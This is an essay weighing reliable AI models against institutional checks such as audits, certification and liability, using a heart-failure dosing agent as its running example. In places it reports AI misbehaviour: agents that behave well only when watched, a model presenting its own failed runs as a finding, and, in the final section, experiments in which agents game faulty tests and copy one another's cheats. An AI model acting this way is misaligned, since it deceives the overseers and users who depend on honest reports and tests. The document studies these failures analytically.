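# Reliable models or trustworthy institutions: where AI safety effort should go

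## The two agendas and the terms used to compare them

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Much of the work serves one of two goals. The first is technical trustworthiness, which means that a model actually behaves as it should, including in rare, hostile and unobserved conditions. The second is institutional warrant, which means that audits, liability rules, certification and similar arrangements give users good grounds for relying on a model, even if they have no expert knowledge of it. Money and skilled people are limited, so anyone who funds or does the work has to choose between the two goals at some point.

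### A hospital and a dosing agent

A hospital might have to decide whether to let an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, adjust drug doses for patients with heart failure. Doctors usually raise these doses in steps while monitoring blood pressure and kidney function, because too high a dose can put the patient back in the hospital. The agent would read the patient's record and home measurements, ask about symptoms and change the dose.

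The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US federal funder, is paying for something close to this. Its programme aims to develop agents that adjust medications, appointments, diet and exercise on their own, with a separate "overseer" system to monitor them in use. In its programme description, *ADVOCATE*, the agency acknowledges that there is no clear way yet to ensure that such agents work safely and effectively at scale. In June 2026 ARPA-H named the teams for the four-year, $62.7 million effort. The agent builders have 24 months from the contract award to apply for authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reported that the FDA had until then approved only predictive AI and no generative systems, so the builders have little precedent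 to follow.

The model would have to choose an acceptable dose both for ordinary patients and for a patient with failing kidneys and an unusual mix of prescriptions. It would also have to hand over to a clinician when the readings make no sense. A patient who wants a stronger drug should not be more likely to get it because they have worked out how to phrase the request. The agent should behave the same way on a Sunday night, when nobody reads the logs, as it did in the vendor's demonstration.

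Even if all of that is true, the hospital might still have no good reason to switch the agent on. Its managers did not train the model and would learn little from looking at its parameters. They can get evidence such as results from a trial on patients like theirs, a report by someone with access to the system and no stake in the sale, a regulator's authorisation for this use, or a contract under which the vendor pays for the agent's mistakes. Each of these is useful to the extent that the maker of a bad agent would have had trouble producing it.

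### Reliance, trustworthiness and warrant

People rely on a system when they act on the assumption that it will perform, so that they are worse off if it does not. The hospital relies on the agent from the day its doctors stop checking each dose. Reliability is how consistently the agent performs a stated task under stated conditions. One measure would be the share of its dose changes that a panel of cardiologists accepts. Technical trustworthiness requires more than a good score on such a measure, because it also covers conditions that no panel has sampled.

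Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe trust as an attitude of the truster and trustworthiness as a property of the person or thing trusted, so either can exist without the other. They define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor" such as goodwill or commitment, which is why a friend who reveals a secret betrays us in a way that a dead light bulb does not. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can meet that extra condition, but the hospital can decide whether to rely on its agent without settling the question.

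*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) connects trust, which is an attitude, to trustworthiness, which is a property of the model. On this account, a person can trust a model only if they stand to lose something when it fails. They trust it with respect to a contract, meaning the behaviour they expect from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. A person trusts a model with respect to a contract if they believe the model can keep the contract and accept vulnerability to what the model does. The model is trustworthy with respect to the contract if it can in fact keep it.

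A claim that a dosing agent is trustworthy should therefore specify the task and the patients it covers. The agent might keep the contract "choose a safe dose" for adults with stable kidney function but break it for patients on dialysis. Regulators work with a similar idea. BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI* (2026) reports that Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, said it focuses on heart failure partly because of the need for a stated "intended use".

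Jacovi and colleagues then define a user's trust as warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they imagine making the model worse and ask whether trust would fall. If doctors trust a dosing agent because its screens look polished, secretly reducing its accuracy wouldn't change their trust, so that trust is unwarranted even if the agent is excellent. Unwarranted trust is a practical danger, and they cite one study in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a clinical tool without significantly raising their accuracy, and another in which data scientists, who knew some of the mathematics, trusted models without good cause. They propose an experiment that measures trust, makes the model worse or better, and then measures trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

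That definition concerns the psychology of a single user. For an organisation, the corresponding notion is warranted reliance, meaning reliance supported by evidence that tracks whether the system is reliable. The same test applies to the evidence, so the hospital's file on the agent supports reliance only if it would have looked different had the agent been worse.

Such evidence can come from a model's reasoning or from its behaviour. If a doctor can follow how the agent reached a dose, and the steps match sound practice, the doctor has what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust. Extrinsic trust rests on results, and they describe it as in essence trust in the evaluation scheme, which a model must be able to pass only if it is capable of keeping the contract. Most hospitals will depend heavily on extrinsic trust, often through an expert who has examined the system for them. Whether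 the expert deserves trust is a question about people, which Jacovi and colleagues leave outside their theory. The institutional agenda begins with this question, because a hospital that relies on an audit or a certificate has to judge the auditor instead of the model.

Since January 2026, Utah has run a modest scheme of this kind in which an AI system operated by the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The system may not alter treatment plans, so its task is easier than the dosing agent's. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* (2026), it covers 192 drugs and recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first months. Doctors agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, or 97% after review by a second doctor. Those figures rest on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI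 prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no reports of serious safety incidents.

If Doctronic's system were worse, the agreement rate would probably fall, though perhaps by less than it should if the reviewers favour their employer's product. The incident count would hardly change, because in the pilot's first phase a licensed practitioner must authorise every request and would presumably stop most of the bad ones. So the clean record supports relying on the system and the doctor together, but it is weak evidence for removing the doctor, which the plan allows once a physician has reviewed the first 250 decisions in a drug category.

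### Four combinations

Reliability and warrant can come apart, and the ways in which they do so call for different remedies.

Ideally, a system is reliable and its users have good grounds for relying on it. The chapter *Clinical Domain* in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* (Davis, 2026) gives the example of a platform at Cleveland Clinic that looks for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinic reports that over more than 760,000 patient encounters, the platform found 46% more cases than older tools and cut false alerts tenfold. Relying on the platform is warranted because the clinic validated it locally before deployment and kept monitoring it afterwards, which would have given the clinic two chances to detect a worse product.

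A hospital can also be right by luck, relying on a sound system for bad reasons. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes an agent that diagnosed more accurately than groups of physicians in simulations built from past patient cases. If MIRA did equally well on live wards, a hospital that bought it for its attractive interface would come to no harm, but it would have bought a poor model with the same interface just as readily, and might do so next time. Confirmed cases are hard to find, because evidence that a system is reliable also gives whoever holds it a warrant for relying on the system. Often the vendor holds that evidence, and the hospital cannot tell a vendor with good private evidence from one with none.

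An unreliable system that seems to come with a warrant is more dangerous. Durán and Pozzi give the human example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients would have changed their minds had they known, but a falsified degree looks much like a real one. Davis's chapter describes a similar problem in software, where hospitals deploy tools based on the vendor's accuracy figures, which then don't hold for their own patients. Davis calls this the more common pattern and says that governance questions tend to come up only after the gap appears in patient outcomes. A false warrant can be worse than none because it removes the caution users would otherwise bring to an unfamiliar tool.

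Some reliance has neither support, as when a doctor asks a general-purpose chatbot for a dose and acts on the answer unchecked. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) describes research by the clinical AI company Doximity that found many dosing errors in such models. Doximity sells a dose-checking tool that beat them in the same research, so its finding deserves somewhat less weight until someone without a product to sell replicates it.

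Refusing to rely on a system can also be a mistake. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish misuse, where trust exceeds trustworthiness, from disuse, where trustworthiness exceeds trust. According to ARPA-H, nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. If a hospital in one of those counties turns down a sound agent because it lacks proof that the agent is sound, some patients stay on the wrong dose or get no drug.

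### Who works on each agenda

Researchers work on technical trustworthiness at frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and in university and nonprofit laboratories. Much of their work concerns alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. A dosing agent trained to reduce hospital readmissions would be badly aligned if it learned to discourage sick patients from going to hospital. Researchers try to prevent such outcomes through training, look for them in the model's internal computations, and run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. They also build safeguards around the model. In ADVOCATE, the company Updoc is separating the conversational part of its agent from a rule system, written by clinicians, that checks every proposed action against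 approved protocols. A Stanford team is building the overseer, which will filter for outliers, apply rules and use an auditing agent for deeper checks.

Regulators, courts, insurers, standards bodies and independent assessors carry out the institutional agenda. An audit is a check by an independent party of a developer's safety claims and practices, using non-public information. The closest equivalent in ADVOCATE is the work of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which ARPA-H has hired to assess technical performance and clinical outcomes separately from the teams that build the agents. Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a standard. For the dosing agent, the closest equivalent is FDA authorisation, for which the rules are unfinished. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*,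 reported that the agency plans to complete its guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft advice on generative AI over the coming year.

Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. It gives a vendor a reason to prevent errors that no outsider would have spotted in advance. It is still unsettled who should be liable when a clinical agent fails. In October 2026, the American Medical Association issued a framework on which clinical tasks agents may perform and who is accountable for them. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, contrasted the framework with the absence of federal regulation. Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, reported that two weeks after releasing the framework, the association divided responsibility among the parties in more detail. These are recommendations from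 a professional body, and courts need not follow them.

Utah's arrangement with Doctronic for AI-driven prescription renewals shows how inconsistent institutional oversight can be. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which removed one of the usual sanctions on bad prescribing. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April it recommended immediate suspension, arguing that every refill requires clinical reassessment. Eleven of its 14 members had signed the letter, as the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted the following day. A pharmacist or patient looking for institutional grounds to rely on the system would therefore have found that one state body had approved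 it and another wanted it stopped.

The two agendas share many tools. A developer runs an evaluation to find out what to fix. If an outsider runs the same evaluation and publishes the result, a hospital can base a decision on it. The hospital has one advantage over a government that must judge a frontier model, because dosing errors happen often enough to count, while the worst failures of a frontier model may be of a kind that nobody has yet observed.

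### What "marginal" means

Marginal value is the risk reduction from the next unit of money or labour, as opposed to the average over all units so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the work so far on making dosing agents reliable prevents 1,000 serious errors a year, and all the work on outside checks prevents 100. Suppose also that the easy improvements to the agents have been made, so another million dollars spent there would prevent 5 more errors, while a million spent on checks would prevent 20. The next million should then go to checks. Most people asked which work matters more would still name the technical work, since without it 1,000 errors would return, and that answer is consistent with spending the next million on checks.

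The recommendation also holds only up to a point, because the yield of checks will tend to drop as more money goes into them. At some level of spending, technical work becomes the better purchase again. It is also a mistake to assume that the field that has received less money must offer the higher yield. The first million spent on audits may prevent nothing if developers refuse access to their systems, or if there are no trained auditors yet. Yields can also depend on one another, because a check that catches bad agents is worth more when there are many of them.

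The answer also depends on who is spending the money. A hospital with a million dollars cannot retrain the vendor's model, but it can pay for a trial on its own wards. A philanthropic foundation could fund either, but it may have money to spare and too few qualified people to hire. In that case, the comparison has to be redone per researcher instead of per dollar.

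## Can institutions justify relying on a model that nobody fully understands?

Outside checks are worth funding only if they can give people good grounds for relying on a model they do not understand. The usual argument that they can compares models to other things people rely on without understanding them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of air travel, arguing that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

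### The argument from aircraft and medicines

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People reasonably rely on aircraft and medicines that they cannot assess.
2. Their reliance is reasonable because a system of checks and sanctions stands behind those products.
3. People who use AI, or whose lives it affects, cannot assess it either.
4. So relying on AI will be reasonable only if a similar system stands behind it.

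Hardly anyone disputes that people reasonably rely on things they cannot assess. Kay points out in *How the skies proved the limits of regulation* that passengers cannot judge whether a plane is airworthy before they board. In *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Klincewicz follows the medical ethicist Rosamond Rhodes in arguing that patients trust the medical profession as a whole, and that without this trust they would have to weigh the risks of every visit to a doctor. Experts also rely on things they do not fully understand. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for decades before pharmacologists worked out how it did so.

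It is harder to show that this reliance is reasonable because of checks and sanctions. A passenger might board simply because planes hardly ever crash. Downer's *Book Review* (2017) of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, a study of airline safety, gives 51 fatal commercial accidents for 1929, or about one for every million miles flown. Anyone who compares that with today's record has good grounds for flying, even if they have never heard of a regulator. But today's record comes from aircraft built and maintained under inspection, and from an industry that studies its near misses. It would be poor evidence about an uninspected aircraft of a new design. A newly released AI model also lacks a long record, so its users need the checks more than airline passengers do.

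Those checks are less direct than passengers might suppose. Downer showed in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009) that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) deputises manufacturers' own engineers to do much of the work of approving new designs. The agency had about three of these designees for every member of its certification staff in 1980, and 11 by 1992. An internal review in 1989 found that FAA staff had handed over practically all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because they did not know the system well enough to check it. Downer argues that more money would not solve this, since judging such machines takes tacit knowledge that comes from working closely with them. The agency therefore assesses the people who build aircraft and relies on their judgment of the designs.

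The FAA's approach works only if someone at the manufacturer knows the machine well. AI users may know as little as airline passengers do, but AI developers know less about their models than aircraft engineers know about their aircraft. No developer can yet explain why a large model recommended one dose over another the way an engineer can explain why a wing bears its load. An AI regulator that copied the FAA would be vouching for developers who do not fully understand their own product.

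Aviation may also be an unusual success. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that undetectable errors can survive the most rigorous assessment of a complex technology, and that civil aviation is the only such technology that seems to be almost perfectly reliable anyway. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) argues that experts can know how reliable jetliners are, but not how reliable nuclear reactors are. Anyone who reasons from aircraft to AI therefore has to show that AI will be more like jetliners than reactors. The argument from aviation does establish that people who cannot assess AI need someone who can, and a reason to believe that person, but it leaves open whether anyone can yet assess the most capable models.

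### What it would take for a model to deserve trust

An institution that vouches for a model has to vouch for some property of it, and philosophers disagree about which. For Annette Baier, a trustworthy person keeps commitments out of goodwill towards those who depend on them. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies this view to AI, along with a related one based on moral obligation. Ryan accepts that users can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its errors, but concludes that they can only rely on it, not trust it, because it feels nothing for them and cannot be held responsible for its actions. Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about AI in medicine. Ryan also worries that calling a system trustworthy lets its makers escape responsibility. *In AI We Trust* covers only narrow AI, which does specific tasks, because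 general systems still seemed speculative in 2020. Its claims about motives may need rethinking for today's general-purpose agents, but the worry about responsibility still applies.

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think Baier's goodwill condition is too specific to humans. People can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer may be yes even if cars have no goodwill. Katherine Hawley's account doesn't have this problem, because it ignores motives and requires only that one avoid unfulfilled commitments. Simion and Kelp ask what an AI's commitments could be. If they come from its design, a cancer detector whose designers left out ordinary tumours would miss those tumours and still keep all its commitments. A car that refused every journey would also meet Hawley's requirement, but nobody would call it trustworthy.

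Hawley saw no need to distinguish trustworthy groups from merely reliable ones. In *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, De Proost and Pozzi (2024) nevertheless extend her commitment-based account of trust to hospitals. They cite software, widely used in US hospitals to allocate care, that referred Black patients considerably less often than white patients. A hospital that uses such software may be failing in a commitment to its patients, so people may be right to distrust it. On this approach, the commitments belong to the organisations around the model, and courts and auditors can hold those organisations to account.

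Ryan argues that trustworthiness requires more than reliability, using an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions, so they can rely on him but have no reason to trust him. His motives matter even to someone who cares only about behaviour, because he would probably act differently if he thought nobody would find out. A model that dosed carefully only when it was being tested would be like him. Technical trustworthiness covers unobserved conditions, so it rules out such a model without appealing to goodwill.

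Simion and Kelp propose instead that an AI is trustworthy to the extent that it tends to meet the obligations that come with its function. A function can come from the designer's intentions or from a history of benefits that explains why things of that kind still exist, as hearts exist because they pump blood. When the two conflict, the history takes priority, so the faulty cancer detector fails at what cancer detectors are for. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, replies that YouTube's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching, and would count as fully trustworthy even if it did so by promoting conspiracy videos. Limiting the theory to systems that aim at accuracy would exclude the recommender, but it would also exclude a useful coding system such as AlphaCode. The theory also has difficulty with new kinds of AI. They have no history of benefits, so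 only the designer's intentions can determine their function, and the problem of bad design returns.

Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, want a theory of trustworthiness that covers more than moral agents but not every reliable tool. Building on Purves and Davis's account of institutional trust, they treat an AI system as part of a larger institution. They argue that a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of its setting, and publicly provides evidence of both. They apply this only to systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm. A dosing agent fits that description loosely, and an agent that writes software hardly fits at all. Requiring public evidence also has the odd result that a dosing agent would not be trustworthy if its vendor kept excellent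 test results secret, though it would dose just as well. It seems clearer to count competence and responsiveness as technical trustworthiness, and public evidence as part of institutional warrant.

In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) focus on public trust in AI as a whole rather than in single systems. Most people are subject to AI without having chosen it, often without noticing, and they cannot form a view of each system. They can instead trust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules that AI companies must follow and the resources for enforcing them. The public needs assurance from expert auditors and visible enforcement, since rules lose their legitimacy when offenders go unpunished. Knowles and Richards also suggest that explaining a model's workings to the public could erode trust by implying that people ought to check the model themselves. This account of how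 public trust grows is plausible, but it helps less in deciding whether the trust is deserved, because a regulator could punish offenders conspicuously and still miss the most dangerous systems.

### A lucky model and a perfect inspectorate

Suppose a vendor trains two dosing agents by the same method from different random starting points and tests neither. One happens to learn to dose safely in all conditions, while the other learns a rule that would harm patients with failing kidneys. The vendor chooses between them by coin toss and happens to ship the safe one to a hospital, which uses it without checking it. No patient is harmed, but by the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, the hospital's trust is unwarranted because it would have trusted the other agent too. Anyone who equates trustworthiness with reliability must still call the agent trustworthy. Yet the safety of the vendor's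 next version will again depend on chance, and the hospital's good experience with this one will be little guide to it.

Suppose an inspectorate is independent, well funded and incorruptible, publishes every finding and punishes every breach. It has to find out whether dosing agents behave the same way when nobody is watching, but it can only check by watching them. An agent that is careful only when watched will therefore pass as easily as one that is always careful.

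The inspectors' integrity cannot make up for a check that fails to distinguish sound agents from unsound ones, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 70% of agents are sound, so the odds that an agent is sound are 7 to 3, and that a useful check passes 90% of sound agents and 30% of unsound ones. By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two pass rates, which is 3. The odds rise to 7 to 1, so a hospital can be 87.5% confident in a certified agent. The perfect inspectorate passes both kinds at the same rate, so its certificate leaves the hospital's confidence at 70%.

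Inspections usually measure only part of what matters, and experts disagree about how much. Testers check whether a jet engine can survive a bird strike by firing birds into it at 200 knots, a speed the FAA sets. Downer reports that a pilots' association doubted whether this was the most severe speed, while the FAA held that faster impacts would stress the blades less. Even honest inspectors with strong legal powers would need engineers to settle that question. Jacovi and colleagues give fairness as an example in AI. It has several formal measures, each of which captures part of what people mean by the word, and no system can satisfy them all. An inspector who applied one measure perfectly might still pass a system that people had good reason to call unfair.

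### The objection that institutional warrant is borrowed

The perfect inspectorate suggests a serious objection to the institutional argument, which is that a certificate justifies reliance only as far as the tests behind it do, and good tests will support reliance only on models that are in fact reliable. If so, institutional justification depends on technical work, and when nobody can build a reliable model, or recognise one, institutions cannot justify relying on any model.

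Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust based on a model's results requires both a trustworthy model and a trustworthy evaluation scheme, whose test cases must match the cases the model will later be used on. Klincewicz gives similar conditions for trusting medical advice, adapted from Irzik and Kurtulmus's work on trust in science. The advice must come from reliable research or practice, and the patient must have good reasons to believe that it does. A patient can have good reasons to trust a licensed doctor and still get bad advice if the doctor reports a false finding.

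The objection is right about where the justification comes from, but secondhand justification can still be valuable. If an auditor the hospital has grounds to believe reads a vendor's private test results and reports on them, the hospital gains a reason to rely on the agent. Institutions can also improve the evidence, since a company that expects an audit has an incentive to run better tests. But they cannot certify a property that no available test can detect. For rare failures, that limit depends largely on how much testing anyone can do.

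### What sanctions and redress can add

Defenders of institutions can reply that people rely on one another partly because they can predict what others will do, and partly because they can punish those who let them down and recover their losses. Potter's female employees can reasonably rely on their employer without testing his character, as long as a court will hear their complaints. Similarly, a hospital whose vendor pays for every overdose has some protection even if nobody can predict how many there will be.

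Redress protects the hospital by lowering the stakes. Let *b* be the benefit of using the agent for one decision, *p* the probability that it fails, *L* the loss if it does, and *c* the share of that loss that the vendor repays. Using the agent pays on average when

*b* > *p* × *L* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose the benefit is $300 and the loss from a failure is $10,000. Without compensation, the hospital needs good evidence that the failure rate is below 3%. If the vendor repays 80% of losses, the hospital only needs good evidence that the rate is below 15%, which a modest trial might provide. Sanctions, by contrast, can reduce the failure rate itself, because a vendor that must pay for failures has a reason to look for them and can use knowledge of the product that no outsider has.

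The comparison with the employer is weak in one respect. An employer can behave better as soon as he decides to, but a developer fined for a bad dose must first work out how to change the model. If nobody knows how to do that, the fine may lead the developer to withdraw the product or pay for research, but it will not make the product reliable. So deterrence too depends partly on technical progress.

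Sanctions and redress are not an adequate answer for some harms. Compensation cannot restore a life, and as Kay observes about airlines, a bad reputation after a crash comes too late for the victims. The fear of having to pay compensation may still protect later passengers, if someone can trace the deaths to their cause. Even that protection disappears when harms are diffuse. Knowles and Richards note that people are less likely to seek legal redress for discrimination by AI because it is hard to detect. Similarly, if an agent slightly underdosed thousands of patients, perhaps none of them could prove a claim.

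Redress also fails when losses exceed what the company owns. A company with $1 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can repay at most 1% of it, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to guard against damage beyond the first $1 billion. A dosing vendor could probably pay what it owed a hospital, but no developer could cover the losses from a pandemic that its model helped someone start. The case for releasing such a model would therefore have to rest on evidence about its behaviour gathered before release.

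## What it means for a model to be reliable in itself

The word "reliable" covers at least six properties, so anyone who gathers evidence about a model before its release has to decide which to measure. A model may succeed often on average, succeed at the same task every time, cope with changed or hostile inputs, signal when it is likely to be wrong, avoid disastrous failures, or keep to its developers' aims when nobody is watching. A model can have any one of these properties and lack the others.

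### Average success and consistency

Developers most often report average success, usually as a score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. The score depends on the mix of tasks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 on an index that combines many benchmarks. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164.

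Benchmark scores can also fail to reflect how well a model does a job. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by hand against the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which covers an earlier round, explains that these scores are the percentage of items on the grading sheet that the output met. Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it. One organisation set and graded these tasks, so the figures may not carry over to other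 jobs. Models can reach an acceptable standard on some tasks, though. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed. Two dosing agents could each choose an acceptable dose in 80% of attempts but fail in different ways. The steady agent is always right for the same 80% of patients and always wrong for the rest. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of being right for any patient on any attempt. A hospital could identify the patients the steady agent fails and stop using it for them. The erratic agent might dose a patient correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday from the same readings, so no group of patients would be safe with it.

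Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks, such as web research, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking. Each model attempted each task five times. For each task, they score consistency as

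(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, and then average over tasks. The steady agent would score 1 and the erratic one 0.36. An agent that failed every time would also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside average success.

Consistency was low across all 15 models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their attempts vary more. Across models released over 24 months, a combined reliability score rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the others, while accuracy rose much faster.

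A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and needs no separate work on it, but a model with a 95% chance of success on every task still scores only 0.81 for consistency. The study used only two benchmarks, and its newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best available. It shows that reliability lagged behind accuracy up to mid-2026, but it is weaker evidence about later models.

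### Robustness and awareness of error

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. They made tools fail at random, changed the format of data and reworded the instructions for each task in five ways. Most models scored near 1 when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording lowered scores more, even though the meaning stayed the same. A dosing agent with this weakness might recommend different doses to a patient who reports "puffy ankles" and one who reports "swollen legs".

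These changes were all accidental, and the study left out hostile inputs, such as instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take control of an agent. A model that handles accidental changes well can still do badly against an attacker, who can search for the one wording that works.

A model that fails often may still be useful if its confidence ratings show when it is likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each model to rate its confidence after each task, then measured the calibration and discrimination of those ratings. Calibration is how closely confidence matches actual success, so a calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A model that reports 80% confidence in every dose, and gets 80% of doses right, is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor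 cannot use its ratings to decide which doses to check. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on customer service tasks but not on general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Epoch's tests include an example of undetected error. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, and it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. According to Hong and colleagues, it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In the later round, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges that Fable 5.2's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. They are probably also harder for users to anticipate.

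### Severity and aims

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so a count of failures is a poor guide to harm. Rabanser and colleagues therefore weight each broken rule by its severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and calculate

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violations).

Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones. Most violations were minor, and the most common kind was wrong charges and refunds. The researchers keep safety out of their combined reliability score because averaging it with other properties would hide rare disasters. But the safety score is itself an average, so it can hide them too. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, always with minor consequences, gets the same score of 0.99 as one that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with the most severe consequences. A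 hospital couldn't tell from the score which of the two agents it was buying.

The study also leaves out a model's aims. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users do not share. The badly aligned dosing agent that discourages sick patients from going to hospital could do so consistently, however a request was worded, and with good reason to be confident that it would succeed. It could do so most freely where nobody checked the result.

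### How errors add up over a long task

Agents often work through dozens or hundreds of steps, so even a small error rate per step can ruin a task. If each step succeeds independently with probability *q* and any error ruins the task, an *n*-step task succeeds with probability *q*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |
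| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

Cutting an agent's error rate per step to a tenth lets it take on a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Improving from 99% to 99.9% accuracy adds less than one percentage point on a benchmark of single steps, but it raises the agent's chance of finishing a 50-step task from about 60% to about 95%.

The formula is too pessimistic where someone can correct errors. If a checker catches and repairs nine errors in ten, an agent with a 1% error rate does as well as one with a rate of 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%. This is a strong reason to have a rule system or an overseer check a dosing agent. But the checker has to act before the patient takes the drug, because a doctor cannot undo the dose afterwards. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore adds recoverability to the properties that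 evaluators should measure in agents that act on the outside world.

Errors may also be correlated, meaning that one makes others more likely. This can help on a single long task. If all the errors fall in 1% of runs, the other 99% succeed, even though the average error rate per step is still 1%. Across many users, correlation makes failures happen together. If an agent doses 1,000 patients a day and gets 1% of doses wrong, independent errors would give about ten patients a day a bad dose, and doctors would soon notice the pattern. If all the errors came from one rare fault, the agent might do no harm for 99 days and misdose every patient on the hundredth.

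Correlated errors also weaken checking. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1%. If both are copies of the same model and miss the same errors, 10% still get through.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Recent experiments show how strongly the errors of AI agents can depend on one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test.

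When agents running on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents where nobody labelled any submission as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

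Cheats spread even when they were caught. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which would make it almost perfect if errors were independent, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Agents that share their work can learn how to make an error even from an attempt that was rejected.

Other measures worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and only 2 after a second warning. Replacing the agent also helped. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the old one's written notes. Among agents whose first record was empty, the rate was 32%.

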